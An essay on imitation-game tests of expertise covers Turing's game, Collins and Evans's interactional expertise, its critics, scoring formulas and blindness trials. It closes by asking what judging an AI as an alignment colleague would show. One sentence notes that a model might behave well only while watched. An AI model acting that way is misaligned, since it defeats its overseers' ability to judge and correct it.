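# Imitation-game tests of expertise and what an AI passing one would show

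## Turing's party game and the kinds of expertise

An imitation game is a test in which a judge questions hidden players and tries to identify which of them belongs to a given group. The British mathematician Alan Turing introduced it in 1950 to explore whether machines can think. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, later adapted it to study expertise. In their version, practitioners of a field question one of their own and an outsider who has learned to talk like them, and try to tell the two apart.

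An AI system can take the outsider's place. Suppose alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, could not tell an AI from a colleague after a long technical discussion. They would know that it can discuss their field as a colleague would. Whether they would also know that it can do the work depends on how talking about a field relates to working in it.

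### The party game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a question about a game, to avoid arguing over the meanings of "machine" and "think". A man (A) and a woman (B) sit out of sight of an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y and must work out which is which. Their answers are typewritten so that the interrogator can't recognize their voices. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly. If asked about the length of his hair, he might reply that it is shingled, with the longest strands about nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to answer truthfully. She can insist that she is the woman, but the man can type the same thing.

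Then a machine takes the man's part. Turing asked whether the interrogator would then be wrong as often as in the game between a man and a woman, so his standard compares two error rates. If, say, interrogators misidentified the man and the woman in 30 games out of 100, a machine would do well when they were wrong about as often with it playing. It would not need to reach the 50 that guessing would produce. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) adopts the philosopher Jack Copeland's reading and therefore scores the interrogator's performance at the end of each game.

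Most people now know a simpler test, in which a judge faces a person and a computer and says which is the computer. *The Standard Interpretation of Turing (1950)* draws the usual conclusion that if we could not tell the two apart, we would have no grounds for holding that one was thinking and the other was not. This version drops the contest between the man and the woman, and with it the error rate that Turing used as his standard of comparison. Turing gave some support for the change, since eight pages after his first wording he has a man take the part of B, and in 1952 he proposed a version with only two players. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) treats this looseness as a strength and argues that he kept varying the design and never fixed a single goal for the imitation. On that view, it makes little sense to ask whether a machine has passed "the" Turing test, and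 one has to ask instead how many judges took part, what rules they played by, and how often they guessed right.

Turing also ruled that the players may brag as much as they like but that the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations". He did not want to penalise a machine for losing a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. He thought questions and answers could still cover almost any field of human endeavour. His examples include a request for a sonnet, which the player declines; an addition, which the player answers after about thirty seconds with a total that is a hundred too low; and a chess problem, in which the player finds the mate. The rule does not limit a test of chess, because players can type their moves, but it greatly limits a test of a field whose work consists of building apparatus or running experiments, because a player can describe that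 work perfectly well without ever doing any.

Failing any version of the game proves little. Turing granted that a machine might think, but so differently from a person that it could lose the game. He called this objection very strong, and answered only that it need not trouble us if a machine does play well.

### Judges from a field

Turing's judge was an ordinary person. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) quotes his later stipulation that the judge "should not be expert about machines", which made the test somewhat easier for the machine, and explains it as a light-hearted challenge to critics who felt sure of human superiority. In Collins and Evans's games, by contrast, the judge belongs to the group being imitated, and so does one of the two hidden players, the non-pretender. The other, the pretender, is usually a person from outside the group. Collins (2018) calls this "a Turing Test with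 humans" in *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups?*

Collins and Evans (2015) recall in *Expertise Revisited I* that Collins was running games with men and women in the late 1980s. He was trying to show that women are better than men at catching men who pretend to be women, but he did not succeed. They now attribute the failure partly to a noisy design, and report that with a more refined version both male and female judges pick out the pretender more often than chance would explain. They began experiments with expertise in mind only in 2004.

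What the game measures depends on the judge. An ordinary judge looks for what people in general have in common, while a nurse questioning a supposed nurse looks for something most people lack. Collins also uses the game to decide what counts as an expertise. He argues that wearing brown shoes is not one, because nobody has to spend time among brown-shoe wearers to do it.

Collins defines an expert as someone whom a specialist community has absorbed into its ways, whether or not that person is right. His reason is practical. Experts disagree constantly, and a sociologist who had to decide who was right before deciding who was an expert would never get started. Two physicists, or two astrologers, can therefore contradict each other and both be experts. Someone who passed an imitation game before a panel of astrologers would have shown a command of astrology as astrologers practise it, but not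 whether the planets influence anybody's life.

### The ladder of expertise

*Rethinking Expertise* (Collins and Evans, 2007) sets out a "periodic table of expertises", part of which ranks how much a person can know about a specialist field. Someone can reach the lower levels just by reading, but the higher levels require spending time with the field's specialists.

The lowest level is what Collins and Evans call beer-mat knowledge, the kind that wins pub quizzes. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises*, a reader's notes on the scheme, gives the example that knowing how a bishop moves does not make someone a chess player. The next level is popular understanding, which people get from serious journalism and popular books. Someone who has read a good book about diabetes can explain to a friend what insulin does. This level of understanding works well enough for settled science but badly for science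 still in dispute. In their 2002 paper, *Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans explain that popular sources condense and simplify, so outsiders often become certain about a dispute long before the scientists at its centre do.

Primary source knowledge is what a person can learn from a field's research papers without contact with its members. A patient who reads journal articles on her illness before seeing a consultant has some of it. It can look very much like expertise, and the sociologist Martin Weinel describes a case where that resemblance did great harm. In an abstract among Cardiff University's *Publications*, he recounts how President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa read some scientific papers on the toxicity of the drug AZT and then barred the public health service from using it to prevent mothers from transmitting HIV to their babies. A few maverick scientists did think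 the drug too dangerous, but the mainstream of the field accepted that it worked.

Mbeki lacked a sense of which papers the field took seriously. Collins and Evans point out that not every publication in a field is credible, and that publication alone does not show which ones are. Their example is a 1996 paper in which Joseph Weber linked bursts of gamma rays to his much earlier claims to have detected gravitational waves, faint ripples in space that violent cosmic events send out. The paper would look like an ordinary scientific article to a newcomer, but physicists in the field ignored it. Domain discrimination is the skill by which members of a field judge which colleagues and papers deserve attention.

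This skill is one form of tacit knowledge, which is knowledge that nobody has put into words and that people pass on through contact or practice. The usual example is riding a bicycle, since a child learns to balance by trying and can't learn it from instructions alone. Collins, who notes that the term is usually traced to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, holds that most of what experts know is tacit and that they learn it through apprenticeship or long membership of a group. In a science, graduate students pick up much of it during their years around a laboratory. Collins also makes the less obvious claim that fluent talk is itself a tacit skill. People learn to speak as a field's members do by spending time with them, and nobody could write the ability down as a set of rules.

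Collins and Evans regard one level of expertise, interactional expertise, as their discovery. It is command of a field's spoken language and the understanding that goes with it, and a person can have it without being able to do the work. For example, a coach who never played a sport may be able to discuss it with players as an equal. The idea took its name from Collins's own fieldwork. Crease (2007), in *Experts*, describes how Collins, who had not studied physics since school, noticed over lunch with gravitational-wave physicists that he was conversing with them without strain. He later passed as one of them in an imitation game. Collins and Evans call a person who has this expertise but cannot contribute to the field a special interactional expert. How well such a person can learn to talk about the field is disputed. The boldest answer is Collins and Evans's strong interactional hypothesis,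 which holds that the person's talk can match a practitioner's in any test that uses only language.

Contributory expertise, the highest level, is the ability to do a field's work and add to it. The player has it, as does the plumber who can repair the boiler as well as discuss it. Practitioners normally have interactional expertise too, because they learned their trade among people who talked about it. One would expect both practitioners and special interactional experts to talk well about the field, so a judge who hears only the talk may be unable to tell them apart.

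The boundary between these two kinds of expertise is not always clear. In *Expertise revisited II*, Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) admit that they could not draw it for literary criticism, where the practice is hard to separate from the discourse. They also find peer reviewers hard to classify, because reviewers mostly read and comment, yet their comments clearly contribute to the science.

The value of interactional expertise, the middle level, is also disputed. Collins and Evans think that nobody could review papers or grant applications without it. In *Spot the physicist*, a review of their book in Physics World, a physicist replied that he would rather have a gravitational-wave paper refereed by a physicist from another specialism than by a sociologist who could pass the test. He argues that experience with mathematics, instruments and data would count for more than a qualitative grasp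 of what the specialists find important. He offers no comparison of actual referees to support this, but his reply does show that someone can fully accept another person's fluency and still doubt their technical judgement.

### Alignment researchers as judges

Alignment research includes laboratory work and work done almost entirely in prose. Some researchers train a flaw into a model and see whether their colleagues can find it. Others trace the computations inside a model to learn how it arrives at an answer, or test whether a training method removed an unwanted behavior or only hid it. Others write arguments about how a system more capable than its overseers might behave and what could restrain it.

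Alignment research has few agreed standards of success, unlike bridge building or chess. Many alignment researchers worry most about systems more capable than any they can study, and a method that works on today's models may not work on those. Good behaviour is also ambiguous evidence, because a model that shares its developers' aims can produce the same transcript as one that behaves well only while someone is watching. Researchers also disagree about which problems matter most. In practice they rely heavily on one another's judgement of what counts as progress, which is the kind of judgement an imitation game uses. Talking about a training run is clearly different from doing one, but some alignment work consists of argument, and there discussing the research is about as hard to distinguish from doing it as it is in literary criticism.

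If alignment researchers acting as judges could not reliably tell an AI from a colleague, they might conclude that it can do alignment research. They might conclude only that it is fluent in the field's vocabulary and standing disputes. Or they might credit it with some intermediate competence such as sound technical judgement, so that it could see why a proposed experiment would not settle the question but could not carry out the project itself. Interactional expertise, as Collins and Evans mean it, is closer to this kind of judgement than to fluency alone, and Collins complains that many readers take it for a thin pretence. A laboratory might give the AI a research problem if it drew the first conclusion, let it only explain the field to newcomers if it drew the second, and ask it to criticise other people's plans if it drew the third.

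## Whether conversation alone can teach a practice

Collins and Evans think that a person can fully understand tennis without playing it if she spends long enough talking with people who do, though most people would disagree. They base this claim on what they call the separation principle, which holds that language and practice both shape how a group understands its world, but that the two are separable and an individual can acquire the understanding from the language alone.

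### A group's practice and one person's talk

The principle comes from a sociological reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy. Wittgenstein used the phrase "form of life" for the shared activities and ways of speaking that give words their meaning, and Collins and Evans treat a form of life as the property of a group. The language of tennis grows out of players hitting balls, disputing line calls and complaining about their backhands, and it would not exist without them. Collins and Evans call this kind of language a practice language.

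An individual newcomer, by contrast, finds the language already in use and can learn it from the people who speak it. Collins and Evans hold that a fluent talker's understanding, meaning what she can show in conversation or in answer to questions, can be as good as a player's for making technical judgements. They do not claim that she could learn to hit a backhand by talking. Collins (2004), in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, likewise holds that a language depends on the kind of bodies its speakers have, but that one person in the community can learn it without such a body.

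Ordinary scientific work provides the best argument for the principle. In *Interactional Imogen*, Collins (2020) draws a field such as gravitational-wave physics as a group of specialists, each with a hammer and anvil representing a practical skill, plus one figure with no tools. A specialist in mirrors has to coordinate with a specialist in data analysis, though neither could do the other's job. They can do this because they share a language. Each specialist therefore understands most of the field through talk, and differs from the figure without tools by perhaps a single practical skill. If conversation could not teach people about practices they don't perform, it would be hard to explain how specialists work together.

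But the argument has a gap. The specialists in the picture have all done some physics, and that experience may be what lets them understand each other's descriptions. A mirror specialist who hears about a fault in a laser can draw on her own years of struggling with apparatus. The smiling figure has no such experience, so he might understand less from the same conversation.

### Madeleine and the talking lion

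Collins worked out the principle during an argument about computers. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had claimed in 1967 that computers would need bodies to be intelligent. Collins recalls Dreyfus arguing that only a virtuoso at a practice could understand it. Douglas Lenat, an artificial intelligence researcher, answered with the case of Madeleine, a woman the neurologist Oliver Sacks described in 1985. She had been blind and severely disabled from birth and could not do simple tasks for herself, yet Sacks reported that she spoke with complete fluency. Lenat attributed her fluency to long conversations with her carers and concluded that a computer without a human-like body could become fluent too.

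Collins agreed with Lenat about bodies but not about computers. He thought Madeleine had become fluent because other people had brought her into their social life, and that nobody knew how to do this for a machine. He held the same view in *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus* (Collins, 2008), which predicts that no machine will pass a well-designed Turing test until someone finds a way to embed it in lived social life, although it may need only a minimal body.

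Dreyfus and Collins also disagreed about why, as Wittgenstein had remarked, we would not understand a lion if it could speak. Dreyfus thought the reason was the lion's body. Its knees do not bend as ours do, so it would have no concept of a chair. Collins thought we would not understand the lion because it would have learned to speak among animals with lion-like bodies and interests. In Collins's view, if people raised a cub that had the capacity for conversation, it would learn to recognise chairs and talk about them, despite its legs.

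Neither case is strong evidence. The lion only illustrates Collins's claim, and Collins and Evans concede that Sacks's account of Madeleine is an unreliable source because Sacks wrote it for another purpose. In 2020 Collins wrote that he had to modify what he had said about both cases. He still holds that a competent human can, in the right circumstances, understand any other human group's culture without taking part in its practices, but he now accepts that there are barriers between species.

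### The strong interactional hypothesis

The strong interactional hypothesis holds that conversation alone can in principle make a person equal to a practitioner in any test of language. It is the strongest form of the separation principle. Collins and Evans offered it as a bold conjecture in the philosopher Karl Popper's sense, a risky claim made so that researchers can try to refute it. They say they did not really believe it. In 2007 they began a series of imitation games in which blind people pretended to be sighted. They expected to find a point where conversation was no longer enough, and were surprised when they did not.

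In *A thousand words is worth a picture*, Collins and Evans (2016) print an exchange in which a sighted judge asked how accurately a person could tell whether a tennis ball had touched the line or landed a millimetre or two out. The blind player replied that tennis players are often badly placed to judge, since they are not usually parallel with the line, and that even a line judge could not detect a gap of one millimetre. The answer is convincing, but a person might reach it by thinking about angles and how small a millimetre is. The blind players had lost their sight in the first years of life, not at birth, so the organisers told the judges to ask only about adult life. Collins and Evans say the experiment may not be perfect but comes close.

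Collins and Evans also explain why the hypothesis is hard to prove or refute. If a journalist spends a year among surgeons and then fails an imitation game, a defender of the hypothesis can reply that she needed ten years. If she passes, a critic can reply that she also learned by watching operations. Refuting the hypothesis would require someone who had every opportunity to learn the language and still failed, while proving it would require someone who passed after learning from language alone. Both kinds of people are rare. Collins and Evans now think the hypothesis needs some modification anyway, because certain congenital conditions affect early brain development. Since nobody has said how much immersion is enough, the hypothesis is harder to refute than their description of it as "bold" implies.

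### An argument about detector noise

In 2000 Collins had a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, an American project to detect gravitational waves. Its detectors, called interferometers, send laser light down two long arms at right angles and compare the light that returns. A passing wave changes the lengths of the arms very slightly, and any other disturbance, called noise, can hide the change. LIGO had a prototype with 40-metre arms, and Barish intended to build machines with 4-kilometre arms for about $100 million. Using arguments from a disaffected LIGO scientist named Bob Spero, Collins said that Barish did not yet understand the noise well enough to go ahead.

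Barish's answer seemed to settle the matter. The prototype was already sensitive to displacements of about 10⁻¹⁹ metres. The new arms would be a hundred times as long, which would improve sensitivity by another factor of a hundred and reach the 10⁻²¹ that the design required. He argued that if the team had already reduced the noise that far, no unknown source could be large enough to ruin the new detector. He allowed that a factor of two might be missing somewhere, but not a factor of 20, and he called the remaining work engineering.

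In the transcript that Collins and Evans reproduce, Collins stops at this point and challenges the reader to work out what he said next to Barish. A reader who has followed each step of a clear explanation may feel that she understands the physics as well as he did, but Collins tells her that she doesn't if she can't think of a reply.

Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a technique that sends light back into the interferometer to strengthen the beam. Barish said it had not. Collins then asked why the new detector would need power recycling if it only had to be longer. Barish explained that a 4-kilometre machine needs more light to overcome shot noise, the random fluctuation that occurs because light arrives as separate photons. The new detector would therefore run in a configuration that the prototype had not fully explored. Collins asked whether some noise might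 depend on the configuration, and Barish said, "Of course." But he classed it as technical noise, which is boring and takes hard work to remove, not the fundamental noise that had been at issue. Collins cited the previous director, Robbie Vogt, who had said that unexpected noise appeared every time the configuration changed. Barish said this was technical noise too.

Collins needed more than vocabulary to ask his question. He had to notice that Barish was treating the two machines as if they differed only in length, and he had to know of another difference that mattered. A colleague might well have raised the same point. But Collins was arguing a case that Spero had supplied, and Barish conceded the point without changing his conclusion. Collins also did not estimate the amount of noise that power recycling would add, which someone deciding whether to build the machine would want to know.

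In *Gravity's Shadow*, his 2004 book about the field, Collins wrote that interactional expertise is almost never a sufficient basis for judgements of this sort. He explained that Barish had to act on his judgement and take responsibility for it, while nothing depended on what Collins thought. He did not attribute this to any lack of understanding. Collins later tried to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis for himself, which led to another heated argument with the physicists. He and Evans now call that attempt futile. Yet in 2020 he maintained that fluent speakers can make practical judgements as good as those of contributory experts. The exchange with Barish supports this for finding the weak point in someone else's argument, but much less for deciding how serious the weakness is.

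### Dependence on practitioners

Collins and Evans call interactional expertise parasitic on the people who do the work. They mean partly that a community that only talked could never have created a practice language, because it would have had no practice to talk about. Perlman quotes their statement in *The Value of Interactional Expertise* that contributory experts "define and develop the content of the language" that everyone else tries to master.

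They also mean that an individual's command of the language will fade or become distorted if she loses touch with practitioners. Someone who left gravitational-wave physics shortly before the first detection in 2015, and heard no more about it, would still be discussing whether the detectors could ever succeed. Collins and Evans present this decay as untested, though Collins's own knowledge has since provided a measured case. A physicist who retired in the same year would also fall behind, so being out of date does not by itself distinguish talkers from practitioners. But a practitioner can go back to the apparatus and find something out, which someone who only talks must wait for others to do.

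### Bodies, site visits and shaken tubes

The philosopher Evan Selinger objected that Madeleine had more of a body than Collins's argument allowed. She had a front and a back, for instance, and could feel the difference between them. In *Interactional expertise and embodiment*, Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins (2007) debate how much this matters. Selinger argues that people need their bodies to acquire language in the first place, and he challenges Collins to show how an entity with no body could become fluent in any language. Collins admits that he had shown less about the irrelevance of the body than he thought, but replies that Selinger's argument requires only a vestige of a normal body. He would rather investigate how much people can extrapolate from limited sensory experience, and how they do it. Dreyfus grants that both have a point but insists that full understanding requires bodily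 engagement.

Selinger and Collins could both be right, because they are considering different learners. A sociologist who goes to live among physicists already has a native language and decades of experience in handling objects, while Selinger is asking how anyone acquires these in the first place. Schilhab (2013), in *Derived embodiment and imaginative capacities in interactional expertise*, suggests that earlier experience helps because people who learn the language of a specialist field re-enact concrete experiences of their own in imagination. For example, someone who has never aligned a laser might imagine trying to hold a torch steady on a distant wall, as they once did. If Schilhab is right, conversation can teach a new practice, but only to someone with enough other experience to draw on.

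Ribeiro and Lima (2016) make a more practical objection in *The value of practice*. Ribeiro took his doctorate under Collins and Evans, then worked with Dreyfus for a year. He distinguishes learning from talk alone, from talk while seeing the work up close, which he calls physical contiguity, and from doing the work. He and Lima argue that the type of immersion determines what a person can understand. Their evidence includes trainees who found it helpful to visit their future place of work. They also say that nobody has produced an example of interactional expertise gained from talk alone, and that Collins, who visited detectors for years, is certainly not one.

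Collins and Evans reply that seeing the work may be an efficient way to learn but not a necessary one. Fieldworkers go where the practitioners are, so almost everyone who learns a field's language has also seen the work. The training programmes were not designed to test longer immersion in talk, so they could not show what it might have achieved. Collins and Evans point to the blind players as a case close to learning from talk alone, since they could not have learned about line calls by watching tennis.

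Collins and Evans also question what Collins gained from looking at detectors. A visitor to one of the sites sees miles of concrete covers, steel tubes in yellow insulation and a control room full of screens, most of which Collins says he does not understand. The visits mostly served to bring him close to people he needed to talk to. The one exception they describe is a visit to TAMA, a smaller detector in Tokyo with unexplained noise. Many people blamed light scattering off the inside of the beam tube, but his host told him that knocking or shaking the tube did not affect the output. At a conference in Kyoto, Gary Sanders, LIGO's project manager, repeated the scattered-light explanation to Collins, who changed Sanders's mind by telling him about the tube. Collins cannot remember whether he shook the tube himself, but he and Evans argue that it makes no difference, since Sanders certainly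 had not shaken it.

The story shows that a description can sometimes replace an experiment. But Sanders was in charge of building a much larger machine of the same type, and he may have found the description so persuasive because he already knew a lot about beam tubes. The story is weaker evidence of what the same words would convey to someone who had never worked with one.

Ribeiro and Lima also returned to Madeleine, describing her as a full social being, a daughter and a friend, whom other people fed, washed and carried, and who gave her opinion on other people's lives. Collins and Evans accept the description and ask where she could have learned about those lives if not from conversation. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that people understand only what they have done, but it does not establish that conversation would have been enough if nobody had fed, washed and carried her.

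Ribeiro and Lima also object to the imitation game itself, which they think measures the judge's skill more accurately than the pretender's. They give the example of a colour-blind judge who knows that people with normal vision wrongly believe the colour-blind read traffic lights by position. He can catch a pretender by asking about traffic lights. Collins and Evans agree that judges affect the outcome. They add that this judge is using interactional expertise of his own, since he has learned from other people how they imagine his life.

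### Who counts as an interactional expert

Other critics accept that some outsiders become fluent but disagree about which of them the category should include. Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, object that Collins puts activists, sociologists, critics, journalists and some science administrators on the same level of knowledge, and think the concept would be more useful if he defined it more strictly. They also think such people are valuable for what they bring to a conversation, which may lead both the outsider and the practitioner to re-examine an assumption. In their view, a test of whether outsiders can fool an expert misses this.

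*The trouble with Madeleine* (Collins 2004) responds to the charge that Collins underrates interactional expertise as an expertise in its own right. Collins and Evans later called it entirely reasonable to study the special skills of people who translate between communities, but they kept that study separate from the basic idea of interactional expertise, which concerns only what a person can learn from language. By 2015 they were also using interactional expertise to explain how men and women understand one another's lives well enough to coordinate, and they admitted that the category was in danger of covering language as a whole.

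In *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise*, Goddiksen finds the definitions inconsistent and needlessly vague. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte (2015) summarize this argument and respond to it in *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise*. Goddiksen separates interactional expertise from "imitational expertise", the ability to pass an imitation game. People from different fields can work together even if they mean somewhat different things by the same words, but someone pretending to be an expert has to answer just as an expert would. Goddiksen also sees no reason in principle why someone could not gain basic interactional expertise from research papers alone.

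Reyes-Galindo and Duarte reply that this overlooks a group's collective tacit knowledge, such as domain discrimination and a shared sense of which problems are worth solving, which a person can acquire only by spending time in the group. By contrast, a student can pick up the trick for solving a textbook problem, or develop a feel for equations, without the company of leading researchers. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte repeat Collins's claim that he would be more likely than a partly trained graduate student to recognise a relevant problem in gravitational-wave physics, though perhaps not a relevant solution.

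Their reply is partly a matter of definition. They define "interactional expertise" as requiring immersion, so a person who had learned only from papers could not have it, however well she talked. An experiment could answer the separate question of whether she would talk well enough to satisfy practitioners.

Plaisance and Kennedy (2014), in *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise*, object to Collins and Evans making the imitation game the mark of interactional expertise. Plaisance and Kennedy would return to a 2002 definition, which required only enough expertise to "interact interestingly" with practitioners and carry out a sociological analysis. Their main example is the AIDS activists who learned the language of medical research and persuaded researchers to change how they tested drugs. Researchers had assumed that they must show a drug to be safe before anyone could prescribe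 it. The activists argued that for patients with a fatal diagnosis and no effective treatment, a drug with serious side effects might do less harm than no drug.

Plaisance and Kennedy think these activists would probably have failed an imitation game, because they were openly critical of the medical establishment and may not have talked like people with academic training. Nobody ran such a game, so this is a guess. But the method does have a weakness, since a judge looking for a colleague may take an unusual opinion as a sign of a pretender, even when the opinion is a good one.

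Collins and Evans deny that they ever made passing a game the criterion of interactional expertise. Most of their experiments compare the pass rates of whole groups, so the results don't measure any one member's expertise. They had already acknowledged that the game might set an impossibly high standard for a fieldworker, and Collins's own pass depended on special rules, including a ban on mathematical questions. But they will not accept "interacting interestingly" as a substitute. They say they wrote the phrase to persuade sociologists to take expertise seriously, not to settle who is competent to judge a technical question. They want a definition that excludes some parents who believed that the MMR vaccine had caused their children's autism. These parents held strong views and had an enormous stake in the matter, but they had no contact with the specialists and so, like Mbeki, lacked domain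 discrimination.

They propose several questions for anyone who claims interactional expertise. How long has she spent in conversation with the specialists? Does she know, without an explanation, which publications they find credible? Could she in principle pass an imitation game that kept to technical substance and hid every sign of her background? They expect most people to answer no to this last question. Someone who does should then work out which of the game's questions she would fail, and whether those failures undermine what she wants to say about the field.

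## How an imitation game is run and scored

In the simplest imitation game, which takes about an hour, the judge and the two hidden players communicate only in writing. Collins, Evans and colleagues (2017), in *The Imitation Game and the Nature of Mixed Methods*, explain that the judge writes the questions, usually six to eight, and sends them to both players. The organisers encourage her to ask about experiences she thinks only her group has, and to ask for examples, details or reasons. A nurse might ask what tends to go wrong on a night shift, which is harder to look up than the normal range for blood pressure. The organisers discourage the judge from trying to work out who is lying, because they want to know how well each player understands the group's life.

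After each pair of answers, the judge guesses who is who, rates her confidence and gives a reason. At the end, she does the same for the whole dialogue, and this final guess determines the score. The earlier guesses help researchers find the question that gave a pretender away. Segersven, Arminen and Simonen (2020) introduced the Sequential Identification Ratio in a study of how active Christians and nonreligious people in Finland tell members of a group from outsiders.

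Confidence ratings are most useful when they have a definite meaning. In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), people imitated a friend, and the judge rated her confidence on a slider from 0 to 100 that restated her setting as the probability that she had picked the right player. Researchers can check such ratings, since judges who claim 80% should be right about eight times in ten. The judge's written reasons show whether she relied on her knowledge of the field, as in "no nurse would leave that patient alone", or on writing style, as in "too many exclamation marks".

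Because the players supply the questions, the answers and the verdicts, researchers can run a game about a field they don't understand. But they depend on the judge to ask good questions, and may not notice when she asks easy ones.

### Live games and second panels

In small games, including Collins's physics trial, players have emailed their messages to a "postman", who passed them on and hid the senders' identities. Larger games run on custom software. Since people type slowly, the software lets each person play three games at once, as judge in one, pretender in another and non-pretender in the third. Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) warn in *The Modified Imitation Game* that someone with several roles may learn something as a non-pretender and use it later as a judge.

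Live games are hard to organise when a study needs hundreds of them or when members of the target group are scarce. Collins and colleagues therefore split the game into four steps. First, they run live games and keep the questions and the non-pretenders' answers. Second, about 200 new people act as pretenders in an online survey, each answering one set of questions, with about ten pretenders per set. Third, software combines each pretender's answers with the matching questions and the non-pretender's answers to make about 200 dialogues. Fourth, around 50 new judges from the target group read eight dialogues each, so two judges read each dialogue, and only these judges' guesses count.

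A second panel lets many people judge the same answers, but its members cannot ask follow-up questions. If a supposed surgeon writes that she would sometimes abandon a keyhole operation for an open one, a live judge can ask what would make her do so. Someone reading the finished transcript finds out only if the original judge asked. The later judges also see the whole dialogue at once, while the live judge sees it build up between moves in two other games. Collins and colleagues therefore treat the two kinds of judgement as not comparable.

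### The identification ratio and the pass rate

The score uses only the final guesses:

Identification ratio = (right guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all guesses

Pass rate = 1 − identification ratio

A "don't know" is included in the total number of guesses but not in the numerator. Suppose 20 judges read a dialogue, and 11 guess right, 5 guess wrong and 4 say they don't know. The identification ratio is (11 − 5) ÷ 20, or 0.30, and the pass rate is 70%.

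The pretender in this example fooled only a quarter of the judges, even though her pass rate was 70%. The pass rate is 100% when right and wrong guesses are equal in number, as they would be on average if every judge tossed a coin, and 0% when every judge is right. If nobody says "don't know", a pass rate of 50% means that three-quarters of the judges guessed right. The pass rate exceeds 100% when wrong guesses outnumber right ones, because the identification ratio is then negative.

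Collins and colleagues note that cautious judges do not affect the pass rate as long as those who say "don't know" would otherwise have split evenly between right and wrong. But they may not split evenly. Suppose 16 judges would, if pressed, divide into 12 right and 4 wrong, for a pass rate of 50%. If four decline to guess, and three of them would have been right, that leaves 9 right and 3 wrong. The pass rate rises to 62.5%, although the pretender's answers are the same. Forcing judges to choose avoids this problem and can reveal an ability they don't know they have.

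### A group expected to pass and a group expected to fail

When judges fail to catch a pretender, the pretender may understand the group well, or the judges may have asked poor questions. Collins and Evans dealt with this by running their early games in pairs. They expected pretenders to do so well in the "chance condition" that judges could only guess, and expected judges to identify the pretenders in the "identify condition". If judges succeed in the identify condition, the procedure can evidently catch at least some pretenders.

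The experimenters chose pairs of groups in which one group hears much more of the other's talk than the other hears of theirs. Colour-blind people grow up among people who see the full range of colours and constantly talk about them, whereas most people with normal colour vision seldom hear colour-blind people discuss their experience. The theory of interactional expertise therefore predicts that colour-blind people will pass as colour perceivers, and that colour perceivers will fail to pass as colour-blind. It makes a similar prediction for perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note without a reference note. People who have perfect pitch live among people who don't, so they should find it easier to pretend to lack it than others find it to pretend to have it.

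*Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) reports that judges could not distinguish people well socialised in a group's language from its full members, but could distinguish those who were not well socialised. The researchers' summary of the colour-blindness trial, reproduced in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008), also describes colour-blind people as "indistinguishable from color perceivers" and attributes this to lifelong immersion in colour perceivers' language.

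The blindness trial followed the same plan. Sighted judges questioned a sighted person and a blind person pretending to be sighted, while blind judges questioned a blind person and a sighted person pretending to be blind. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, gives the results as 86% for the blind pretenders and 13% for the sighted ones. If these are pass rates by the formula above, and no judge answered "don't know", the sighted judges were right about 57% of the time and the blind judges about 93–94%.

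The very large gap between the two halves supports the prediction that blind people imitate sighted people better than sighted people imitate blind people. It is weaker evidence that blind pretenders were indistinguishable from sighted people. Collins says the colour-blindness, perfect-pitch and blindness trials had few participants, and a small trial can easily miss a modest ability to detect pretenders.

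The pairing also has a weakness as a control, because the two halves used different judges. Blind judges may be better at this game. They have probably heard many sighted people misdescribe blindness, and may know what to ask, like the colour-blind judge who asks about traffic lights. Sighted people have had little reason to wonder what a blind person would get wrong about sight. A closer control would have the same judges question both kinds of pretender. In a test about physics, for example, one panel could question someone who had spent years among physicists and someone who had only read their papers.

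### Imitated accounts of crossing a street

Arsal and colleagues adapted the game for psychological research and gave the prediction about blind pretenders a harder test. They recorded eight blind people (seven blind from birth and one from age three) and eight sighted people who had little contact with the blind. Each person imagined crossing a road at a junction with traffic lights and thought aloud about what they would notice and decide. They did this once as themselves and once pretending to be a member of the other group, which produced 32 accounts.

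One blind speaker described how they cross the street by judging the flow of traffic by ear, lining up with the straight part of the kerb and waving a hand to warn turning drivers. When pretending to be sighted, the same speaker mentioned the walk sign and making eye contact with a driver.

The researchers then recruited 221 judges, including blind people, sighted people with little contact with the blind, and sighted orientation-and-mobility specialists. These specialists teach blind people to get around and had on average 13 years' experience. The judges read or listened to the accounts one at a time and decided whether each was genuine. They knew which group the speaker claimed to belong to but could not ask questions or compare two accounts side by side.

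The study measured sensitivity (d′), which compares how often a judge accepts genuine accounts with how often she accepts imitations. A judge who accepts both equally often scores zero. The judges tended to answer "genuine", and using d′ keeps that tendency from distorting their scores. The table gives d′ for each group, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Judges | Sighted people pretending to be blind | Blind people pretending to be sighted |
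|---|---|---|
| 46 blind people | 0.94 (0.61 to 1.26) | 0.24 (−0.08 to 0.57) |
| 39 sighted mobility specialists | 0.68 (0.35 to 1.01) | 0.40 (0.07 to 0.73) |
| 136 other sighted people | 0.44 (0.15 to 0.73) | 0.67 (0.37 to 0.96) |

Blind judges caught sighted pretenders, as expected, but sighted judges also caught blind pretenders, which Arsal and colleagues had predicted they would not. An unbiased judge would be right about 68% of the time with the blind judges' d′ of 0.94, and about 63% of the time with the sighted judges' d′ of 0.67. Under the measure's standard assumptions, judges this sensitive would do somewhat better with pairs of accounts, and the pass rates would be roughly 64% for the blind pretenders and 51% for the sighted ones. The order is the same as in the Cardiff trial, but the difference is far smaller, and the confidence intervals for the two groups of judges overlap.

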